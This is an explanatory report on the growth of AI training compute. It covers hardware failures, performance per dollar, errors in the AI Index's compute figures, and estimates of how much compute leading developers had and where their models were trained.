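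The individual chips were fairly reliable. The 16,384-chip cluster had one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, or one for every 5.8 years of chip time. But at the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

Developers limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of the records that the update method needs. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. If they save every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average, and restarting takes additional time. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which re-establishing communication among 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds, or almost 17 minutes.

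Meta kept its chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time. If that figure applies to the same 54 days, each interruption cost less than 17 minutes on average, including lost work. Meta had shortened the time for saving and restarting, and automated most repairs, so staff had to step in substantially only three times. (Checkpoints caused a problem of their own. When tens of thousands of chips pause together, a data centre's power use can change by tens of megawatts in an instant.)

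Some faults are hard to find because they produce no error message. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, about 10% of training incidents over three months were jobs that hung. Wan and colleagues describe one that took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another case, some GPUs produced wrong results without warning, and engineers needed more than eight hours of tests to identify the faulty GPUs. Such errors spread quickly because data parallelism averages one chip's bad gradient into every copy of the model.

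To avoid leaving thousands of chips idle during a search for the exact fault, ByteDance's software removes a whole group of suspect machines, brings in spares that have already passed their checks, and restarts from checkpoints saved on other machines in the cluster. It can save a checkpoint after every training step while slowing the run by less than 0.9%. One three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. In 17% of the incidents, engineers had deliberately restarted a job to change the code or data.

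Going from 90% to 97% adds only about 8% to a run's training compute. Checkpoints and quick recovery help more by making runs of several months possible. Without them, Meta would have had to start again every few hours.

### What a fixed budget buys

The amount of compute a fixed budget buys depends on performance per dollar. A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much gives a developer no more compute for the same money. It may still help, because a run with fewer chips needs less communication and has fewer failures.

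Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 kinds of chip, weighted by quarterly spending on each. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as powerful, so it offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

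Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the similar H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Because the three-year average includes this one large jump, it is not a reliable basis for estimating a long-term rate.

The estimates of 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar and 1.41-fold growth in speed per chip cover different years and measure different things. For performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't count as a gain. Developers who also move to a lower precision can therefore increase their FLOP per dollar by more than 49% a year. However, the estimate uses peak speeds and only the chip's price, excluding the server, network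 and electricity. It also values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer.

If computing power per dollar grows by 49% a year, a fixed chip budget buys about 7.3 times as much computing power after five years. Over the same period, training compute that grows fivefold a year increases 3,125-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the improvement in computing power per dollar accounts for only a quarter of that increase. The remaining growth, about 3.4-fold a year, has to come mostly from higher spending, since longer runs also use more chip time. This is close to the 3.5-fold annual rise in training costs that Epoch AI reports.

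## How does the AI Index report compute growth?

The AI Index is a yearly collection of statistics on AI research, business, education, policy, public opinion and compute from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). It grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on AI. Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019), in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, describe its mission as providing "unbiased, rigorously-vetted data" to policymakers, journalists and the general public, among others. The Index takes almost all of its compute figures from other organisations, using OpenAI in 2019 and Epoch AI in 2025 and 2026.

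### Borrowed doubling times

Perrault and colleagues reported that compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. They took this rate from OpenAI, along with the 300,000-fold increase and the methods for estimating a model's compute. OpenAI's series ended in late 2017, so by December 2019 the claim covered about two years without data. At that rate, compute would have grown another 200-fold in that time, but even GPT-3, in 2020, used at most about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

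Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gave a doubling time of about five months for notable models and attributed it to "new research", which was Epoch AI's. That figure is closer to what Epoch AI had found for frontier models in 2024 than to its 5.9 months for all notable models. Rounding or a later version of the database may explain the difference. The difference matters because, over ten years, doubling every 5.0 months gives about 13 times as much growth as doubling every 5.9 months.

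The drop in reported growth from 11.5-fold a year in the earlier edition to about fivefold in the later one is not evidence of a slowdown, because the Index had switched from OpenAI's 15 hand-picked systems to Epoch AI's much larger database. Growth probably did slow somewhat around 2018, but comparing the two editions cannot establish that.

The Index and Epoch AI both give a doubling time of about five months because they are reporting the same estimate. Sometimes they also share wording, as when Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) both state that Nvidia's chips "currently account for over 60% of total compute". Stanford HAI credits Epoch AI under its charts of models and chips. It also does some calculations of its own, such as its estimate of 72,816 tons of carbon emissions from training Grok 4.

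A better test is for other researchers to collect their own sample, as Sevilla and colleagues did when they found slower growth than OpenAI had.

### From three hours to 88 seconds

In the 2019 report, Perrault and colleagues also wrote that the time needed to train a large image classifier on cloud infrastructure fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds by July 2019. They gave the interval as "a year and a half".

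Most of the underlying data came from DAWNBench, a contest run by Stanford University's DAWN project. Entrants trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, until it reached 93% top-5 accuracy. That means that for 93% of the test images, the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They competed on training time and on cost. These are some of the results that Stanford DAWN lists:

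| Date | Entrant and hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Stanford DAWN, 4 M60 GPUs | 13 days 11 hours | $2,323 |
| October 2017 | Stanford DAWN, 8 K80 GPUs | 10 days 4 hours | $1,113 |
| January 2018 | Defense Innovation Unit, 8 V100 GPUs | 14 hours 38 minutes | $358 |
| April 2018 | fast.ai, 8 V100 GPUs | 2 hours 57 minutes | $72 |
| September 2018 | fast.ai and Defense Innovation Unit, 128 V100 GPUs | 18 minutes | $118 |
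| September 2018 | Google, one Cloud TPU | 2 hours 45 minutes | $12.60 |
| May 2019 | Huawei, 128 V100 GPUs | 2 minutes 43 seconds | not given |

A small team achieved the 18-minute run. Howard (2018), in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes*, reports that fast.ai, a group that teaches and develops machine learning, entered the contest in April with a single rented Amazon machine. Google won on speed with a cluster of its TPU chips that the public could not use. Howard and a colleague then joined Yaroslav Bulatov of the Defense Innovation Unit, the US Department of Defense's office in Silicon Valley, and rented 16 of the same Amazon machines, with 128 chips in total. Google had used the same number of chips, and the team finished about 40% faster than Google.

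Much of the speed came from software. The team started with small images and enlarged them during training, since a network can learn from low-resolution images early on. They also stopped cropping rectangular photographs to a square when testing the network, which cut the time to reach 93% accuracy by 23%.

Howard gives the cost as about $40, while DAWNBench lists $118.07, probably because the team used spot instances, which cost about 70% less than Amazon's regular machines. That discount would reduce $118.07 to about $35, and Howard's figure also includes the time spent setting up the machines.

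None of DAWNBench's October 2017 entries took three hours, the training time that the technical chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* gives for that month. One page later, the same chapter describes an October 2017 run that took more than 13 days. DAWNBench's first three-hour entries date from April 2018, so someone probably matched the contest's earliest date with a later result. The chapter also gives the wrong length for the period from October 2017 to July 2019, which is 21 months.

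The figure of 88 seconds is also a mistake. It comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark into which DAWNBench was due to merge, and a note below the AI Index's chart writes it out as "1 minute and 28 seconds". According to The Register's *Congrats, Nvidia and Google* (2019), Google's winning time was 1.28 minutes:

1.28 × 60 = 76.8 seconds

*Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) gives the time of Google's official entry as 76.9 seconds, which confirms that someone misread a decimal fraction of a minute as seconds. The Index's error made Google's machine look about 11 seconds slower than it was. VentureBeat's *MLPerf Google Cloud TPUs and Nvidia break AI training records* converted two of Google's other results correctly, from 0.85 minutes to 51 seconds and from 1.21 minutes to 1 minute 12 seconds.

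The accuracy target had changed as well. insideHPC's *Google Cloud and Nvidia set new training records on MLPerf v0.6 benchmark* (2019) gives MLPerf's target as 75.9%. This is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first guess. The Index acknowledges the difference in a note but still compares the two results directly in its headline claim.

Using DAWNBench results alone avoids this problem. The best time fell from about 10 days in October 2017 to 2 minutes 43 seconds in May 2019, a factor of about 5,400. The Index's figures imply a factor of only about 120, so its claim greatly understated the change. But the 2017 runs were easy to beat because they used old chips and a deeper network than most later entries. Measured from April 2018, when fast.ai needed three hours, the factor is 65.

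Perrault and colleagues added that the cost had "fallen similarly". The AI Index puts it at $2,323 in October 2017 and slightly over $12 in September 2018, a 184-fold drop in 11 months. The $2,323 run was the more expensive of the two from October 2017, and the $12 run took almost three hours on a single Google chip unit. The Index gives no price for the "88-second" run.

### Why a faster run is not a larger one

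Adding chips shortens a training run even if the training compute stays the same. Fast.ai's April run used 8 chips for 2.96 hours, or 23.7 chip-hours. The 18-minute run used 128 chips for 0.30 hours, or 38.6 chip-hours. Training time fell by a factor of ten, but chip-hours rose by 63%, and so did the cost at Amazon's regular prices.

Google's MLPerf entry ran for 76.9 seconds on 1,024 chips, or 21.9 chip-hours, slightly less than fast.ai's April run. The accuracy targets differ, but the chips have similar rated speeds. Nearly all of the fall from three hours to 77 seconds therefore came from using 1,024 chips at once instead of eight.

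Using so many chips was somewhat wasteful. AIwire's *Nvidia, Google Tie in Second MLPerf Training ‘At-Scale’ Round* (2019) calculated from a smaller Google system that one chip would need 11.25 hours for the same task, so the full cluster used nearly twice as much chip time. This is partly because larger batches can require more passes over the data. For an object-detection network, Kumar and colleagues needed 22% more passes when they raised the batch size from 256 to 1,024 images, and a further 27% at 2,048.

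Even at its full rated speed, Google's cluster could have performed only this many operations in the winning run:

1,024 × 1.05 × 10^14 × 76.9 ≈ 8.3 × 10^18 FLOP

GPT-3, released ten months later, took about 36,000 times as much. A contest with a fixed accuracy target cannot show growth in training compute, because the task never gets larger, and progress may even reduce the compute needed. In 2019, Huawei used 5.8 chip-hours on 128 V100s, less than a sixth of what fast.ai had used on the same number of V100s.

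The contest results show more about what customers could rent. In 2018 the public could not use Google's fastest cluster, but by July 2019, according to The Register, anyone wanting to match the record could rent 1,024 of the newer TPUs from Google's cloud. AIwire reported that Google described itself as the first public cloud provider to beat privately installed systems on three of the MLPerf tests.

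Howard argued more broadly that cheap rental let small groups work at the cutting edge and that important results had never depended on big computers. The 18-minute run supports the first claim for a problem the size of ImageNet. It is less relevant to frontier models, which need many more chips for months. At the regular price that DAWNBench used, even fast.ai's 16 machines would have cost about $845,000 for 90 days.

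### More compute, less disclosure

The 2026 AI Index charts training compute up to Grok 4. Stanford HAI describes growth of "several orders of magnitude" but gives no yearly rate for individual models. It took the model data from Epoch AI's database on 12 February 2026 and warns that a hand-picked set of notable models is not a census.

The same edition reports that developers now disclose little about their models. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 whose access type Epoch AI recorded, developers released 80 without training code and only four with open-source training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer give the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI cautions that this apparent plateau probably reflects missing data.

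The AI Index is less cautious about compute, stating that training compute "can be estimated independently" and has continued to rise. But good estimates depend on the same details that developers now withhold. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found that Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of closed notable models, and some of those entries do not come from the developers.

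The evidence for a continued rise is therefore much weaker after mid-2025. Stanford HAI acknowledges the problem when it compares countries. Its chart shows American models using more compute than Chinese ones, but the institute notes that nobody can fully substantiate this for recent years.

### The world's chips and one model's compute

The 2026 chapter reports that the capacity of AI chips worldwide has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Its overview, after discussing notable models, describes this as growth in "the computing power behind these models", but a later passage clarifies what the figure measures.

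Most of those chips are not used to train the largest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The laboratories also use much of their share to answer customers' questions and run experiments.

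Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with 3.3-fold for the total capacity of the world's AI chips. Confusing the two rates would produce a large error over three years, because fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 125 and 3.3-fold growth by 36. The rates are compatible because a training run's compute depends on how long it lasts as well as on the capacity of its chips. If the largest run always used the same share of the world's chips but lasted 1.5 times as long as the year before, its compute would grow about fivefold a year (3.3 × 1.5 ≈ 5).

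The rate of 3.3 also does not match the Index's own chart. The chart shows the total capacity of the chips sold so far, in H100-equivalents:

| End of year | Capacity, in millions | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | |
| 2023 | 1.57 | 5.6-fold |
| 2024 | 6.88 | 4.4-fold |
| 2025 | 17.07 | 2.5-fold |

From the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, the average is:

(17.07 / 0.28)^(1/3) ≈ 3.9-fold a year

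At 3.3-fold a year, 0.28 million would have become about 10 million instead of 17 million.

One reason for the mismatch is that the two figures measure different things. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, explains that Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold trend to the computing power sold in each quarter. The chart adds up all sales since the start of 2022 and leaves out earlier chips, so it starts from zero, and a total that starts from zero grows faster at first than the sales that feed it. If quarterly sales had grown at exactly 3.3-fold a year from the beginning of 2022, the total would have been this many times larger at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2022:

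(3.3^4 − 1) / (3.3 − 1) ≈ 51

That is 3.7-fold a year, which accounts for most of the gap between 3.3 and 3.9.

Much of the rest probably comes from companies whose data starts later. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google, and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei, although Stanford HAI gives 2022 for Google. In the chart, chips from companies other than Nvidia rise from 0.21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 0.56 million a quarter later, largely because Epoch AI started counting more companies.

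A small number of missing chips would be enough to have this effect. Adding 0.2 million H100-equivalents to both the 2022 and 2025 totals would lower the growth rate from 3.9-fold to 3.3-fold a year, because that amount is about 70% of the 2022 total but only about 1% of the 2025 total.

The last quarter's data are incomplete too, which lowers the apparent growth. The chart shows an increase of only 0.53 million H100-equivalents in the final quarter of 2025, down from 3.90 million in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's data for Nvidia ran only through October. By May 2026, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of all chips sold by the end of 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents and put growth in 2025 at about threefold. Using 20 million as the end point raises the three-year average to 4.1-fold, further from 3.3.

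These are also estimates of sales rather than counts of chips. Epoch AI pieces them together from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press, as described in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate as 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold. The chart's 3.9 falls inside that range, but this does not make the two figures consistent, because the interval refers to growth in quarterly sales.

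The 3.3-fold rate was already an average over years with very different growth. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that quarterly sales had grown roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Another Epoch AI estimate is that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year.

### How to check a growth figure

To interpret a growth figure, a reader needs to know what is growing and whether the figure is a yearly amount or a running total. The 2026 Index is unclear on the second point in another passage, where Stanford HAI writes of 84 notable models trained on Nvidia's A100 chips in 2025. The accompanying chart is cumulative, so the 84 models date from several years. Its totals for all chips add up to 317 models, far more than came out in 2025.

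It helps to know who first calculated the rate and when their data end. Several publications that use the same source count as one estimate, and a rate "since 2012" may cover only the first few years after 2012.

Differences between editions are not reliable evidence of trends, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. For 2024, the 2025 edition counted 58 notable models from the United States, China and Europe, while a chart in the 2026 edition shows 98 worldwide. Some of the difference comes from including other countries, but much of it is probably due to late additions.

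Readers can check the published growth rate by recalculating it from the first and last values. If the two rates differ, they can check whether the first value leaves anything out, since a small omission there can change the rate far more than a large one in the last value.

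## Where were the largest models trained, and who owned the machines?

Developers trained the best-known record-setting models either on machines that they or their parent companies owned, or on clusters that a cloud company had reserved for them. None of these models was trained in the public cloud, where any customer can rent machines by the hour.

| Model | Release | Machines | Owner | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
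| AlexNet | 2012 | two consumer graphics cards | its developers | in-house |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | Google's GPUs and TPUs | Google | in-house |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | a cluster of V100 GPUs | Microsoft | dedicated rented |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | a cluster designed with OpenAI | Microsoft | dedicated rented |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | TPUs in several data centres | Google | in-house |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | in-house |
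| Grok 4 | 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | in-house |

Of the models that set records for training compute, only OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 ran on rented machines, which belonged to Microsoft. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's machines, and that model may have held the record briefly in early 2025. Google trained PaLM, which set a record between GPT-3 and GPT-4, on its own TPUs.

### Before anyone needed to rent

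AlexNet needed so little hardware that its developers had no reason to rent any. They trained it on GTX 580 cards, which Nvidia sold mainly to people who played video games. OpenAI's calculations list similar hardware, in quantities a university laboratory could buy, for other well-known results of the next few years. VGG, an image-recognition network, trained for 15 days on four Titan Black cards, and the speech-recognition system Deep Speech 2 trained for five days on 16 Titan X cards.

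By 2016 the largest projects had outgrown such machines. Xception, another image network, used 60 GPUs for 30 days, and an automated search for better network designs used 800 for 28 days. Both came from Google, which already ran large data centres for other purposes. OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that big companies had an advantage, because most neural-network compute still went to inference and a company with many chips for inference could switch some of them to training.

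AlphaGo Zero also ran on Google's machines. Google had designed its TPU chips for its own data centres and had used them there since 2015. In its paper on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind gives only part of the hardware: 64 GPUs adjusted the network's weights, and the finished program played on four TPUs. For AlphaZero, the successor, DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs just to play the practice games, and Google never rented that generation to customers. (DeepMind wrote that it had trained AlphaGo Zero's network "on the Google Cloud". Since Google owned DeepMind, the run still counts as in-house.)

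Amazon began renting out GPUs by the hour in November 2010, almost two years before AlexNet, though each machine had only two. Services better suited to deep learning followed in 2016 and 2017. Amazon introduced machines with up to 16 GPUs in September 2016, Microsoft opened its GPU machines to all customers that December, and Google released a trial version of its own in February 2017. Google began renting out TPUs in February 2018, four months after it announced AlphaGo Zero.

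OpenAI used these offers to train OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. In June 2018 it reported training the system on 256 GPUs and 128,000 ordinary processor cores, all rented from Google Cloud. The cores were "preemptible", which means Google charged less for them but could take them back at short notice. OpenAI could tolerate this because the cores were playing practice games, and losing a core meant losing only the game in progress. By OpenAI's later count, the training took about 770 petaflop/s-days, less than half as much as AlphaGo Zero, so this very large rented run did not set a record.

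### A machine for one customer

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. In May 2020 Microsoft described a cluster it had built solely for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores. In its GPT-3 paper, published the same month, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the model on V100 GPUs in part of a cluster provided by Microsoft. OpenAI did not name the cluster, but the timing and description fit the new machine.

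The cluster used to train GPT-3 was formally part of Azure, Microsoft's public cloud, but only OpenAI could use it. Hourly rental would have suited GPT-3 badly because training required thousands of chips on one fast network, which a provider with a shared pool can offer only by keeping the chips idle until a customer requests them. OpenAI Five, by contrast, could use scattered, interruptible processors because each worked mostly alone. For GPT-4, OpenAI and Microsoft went further and designed the cluster together.

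OpenAI has since divided its business among several cloud providers. Epoch AI names Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out Nvidia GPUs, as OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026. OpenAI also signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Oracle runs the Abilene campus, the first working site of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of dedicated data centres. CoreWeave reported contracts with OpenAI worth $22 billion, all signed in 2025.

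These supply chains can have more than one layer. A single customer provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Epoch AI is almost certain that it was Microsoft. A company that buys computing from Microsoft may therefore be using chips owned by CoreWeave. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", very likely OpenAI, had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

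### Anthropic and Project Rainier

Anthropic has never depended on one type of chip to the same degree. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Amazon and Google were its main suppliers up to 2025, and Anthropic calls AWS, Amazon's cloud division, its "primary training and cloud provider". Anthropic has also built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip and cloud, which took years to develop, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The software keeps costs down and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. This matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that they might put their own needs first.

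Besides the Project Rainier campus in Indiana, Amazon has a data centre in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At least one industry analyst also attributes this capacity to Anthropic. Epoch AI thinks this is likely but is less sure that Anthropic is the only user there. Based on the two sites, Anthropic appears to have had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium chips by the end of 2025.

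The buildings are ordinary, with an air-cooled design that SemiAnalysis describes as identical to that of AWS data centres five years older. The campus stands out for its chips and the customer they serve. SemiAnalysis's forecast of just under a million Trainium2 chips at the largest site looks about right. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus added about 200,000 H100-equivalents in the first half of 2026. At roughly two-thirds of an H100 per chip, that adds 300,000 chips to the 700,000 already there.

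In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, but it did not give the split between the two uses. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of the chips by early 2026. If the two counts refer to about the same time, Anthropic was using about 70% of them, although Amazon rents them to anyone. Under an agreement made in April, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years in return for up to 5 gigawatts of further capacity from Amazon.

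### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over time, and it did so in units of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting power into computing capacity takes two more numbers, the power each chip needs and its speed:

H100-equivalents = power / power per chip × speed relative to an H100

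An H100 accounts for about 1,275 watts of its server's power. Epoch AI adds roughly 14% for other computing equipment, such as network switches, which makes 1,453 watts. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts on the same basis but is 2.53 times as fast. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could thus have powered:

1.9 × 10^9 / 1,453 ≈ 1.3 million H100-equivalents, if every chip were an H100

1.9 × 10^9 / 2,090 × 2.53 ≈ 2.3 million, if every chip were a GB200

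The true mix of chips lies somewhere in between. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so the chips it added in a given year probably resemble what Nvidia was selling around then. Epoch AI therefore divides each year's added power among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to their sales, allowing about three months for installation. Its estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

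The same method gives about 103,000 at the end of 2023, so OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years while its power use grew 9.5-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt. The growth in power is uncertain, however, because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt. The 2023 figure of 0.2 gigawatts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, so power use grew between about 7.5-fold and 13-fold.

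OpenAI also did not specify whether its figures cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI considers it 90% likely that they cover only the computing equipment. If they cover the whole facility, OpenAI would have had only a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

Spending provides a fairly independent check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate OpenAI's hourly spending at the end of 2025, then divided that by the going hourly price of an H100 to get 1.64 million H100-equivalents. This agrees well with the estimate from power. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power, but their error ranges overlap.

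### How much did Anthropic have?

Anthropic has published no such series. The main evidence for its capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in looking bigger than Anthropic, and it was guessing at another company's affairs, so Epoch AI allows for a large error in either direction. It assumes that Trainium2 chips took about 52% of the power. They provide about 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the Nvidia and Google chips that took the rest provide about 977. Weighting each by its share gives roughly 865, and so:

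1,377 megawatts × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

The 90% interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the power figure. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% would lower the estimate by only 15%.

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, about 42% as much as OpenAI, but according to the memo it had almost three-quarters of OpenAI's power. If its computing capacity had also been 42% of OpenAI's, it would have had about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the interval. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity too late in the year to affect the annual bill much, and that Amazon's and Google's chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

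The higher estimate seems more plausible. The Rainier sites alone account for 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of 730,000 would leave very little room for the many Google and Nvidia chips Anthropic was also renting.

The totals for the two companies differ slightly in what they include. When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude through its own cloud, Anthropic pays for the compute, so Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. It makes up roughly 10% of the 2025 total. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, Microsoft pays, so Epoch AI leaves that compute out. Including it could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's figure. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own nearly all of the machines under either count.

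### The developers with machines of their own

Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest developers, in H100-equivalents, put the owners and the renters side by side:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5-fold | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
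| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8-fold | Google |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7-fold | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0-fold | Meta |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 3.1-fold | SpaceX |

(For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI also gives a slightly lower figure of 615,000.)

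By these central estimates, the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and rented about half of them. Neither owners nor renters had a clear lead in capacity. OpenAI may have had slightly more than DeepMind, but the interval for DeepMind is so wide that DeepMind could just as well have had more.

DeepMind's figure is uncertain because Google does not publish how it divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were up and running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI compute goes to Google Cloud. That half includes machines that outside customers rent, but also the ones that answer business customers' questions to Gemini, Google's own model. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which also has to supply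 services such as advertising:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

3.4 million × 46% ≈ 1.6 million H100-equivalents

Both percentages are educated guesses, based partly on a line in Google's accounts that is mostly shared AI research. That line came to $16.8 billion in 2025, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. DeepMind also gets more for its money, because it uses Google's own chips and pays no cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI suggests this may save more than half compared with renting Nvidia chips.

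Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 1.7 million were in operation. Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division, shares these chips with the systems that choose posts and advertisements. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its language models, about 15% of its AI compute at the time. In early 2025 it told investors that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. Epoch AI estimates the research division's share of compute at about half, but calls the basis for this estimate "vibe-sy".

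The figures for xAI are more certain because most of its chips are at two sites. The company first rented its chips, training Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s from Oracle. The first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 began running in September 2024, and another 100,000 followed by about February 2025. A further 30,000 newer GPUs brought the site to about 276,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 opened around October 2025 with 110,000 GB200s, which roughly doubled the total. xAI probably still rented between 30,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents at that point.

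xAI's small total makes its record more surprising. When it was training Grok 3, it had about half as much capacity as OpenAI and less than half as much as DeepMind. But most of it was in a single new cluster, and xAI had few customers to serve. This suggests that a developer's total capacity is a poor predictor of who will run the largest training run, at least while the leading companies are within a factor of two or three of one another.

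### Everyone rents from everyone

In 2026 it became much harder to distinguish owners from renters, mainly because of Colossus. SpaceX said in its IPO prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while giving Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus and Colossus 2. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

Later deals enlarged this. Forlini reported that Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX between May and October came to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. In *Anthropic, Amended*, a newsletter about Anthropic's revised prospectus, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) put the bill at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

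These terms fit neither of the usual kinds of rental. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 to itself, as it would with a dedicated cluster, but a dedicated cluster normally comes with a commitment of several years. Although this contract runs to 2029, it guarantees Anthropic very little of that period, and the cluster could change hands again within months.

Renting out machines has become a large business for SpaceX. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. An unnamed customer paid SpaceX $5.0 billion that quarter, and according to Cape Fear Advisors, Bloomberg has identified the customer as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right and the payments were all for computing, a competitor supplied about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue.

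Google is a customer as well. It agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month, even though it probably owns more AI compute than any other company and rents TPUs to Anthropic. The price gives an idea of how scarce chips had become:

$920 million / (110,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $11.50 per GPU-hour

In an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI cites, a GB200 cost $3.30 an hour to rent on a three-year contract. Google's deal may include more than the chips, and rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, but neither seems enough to explain why the deal's price is three and a half times as high.

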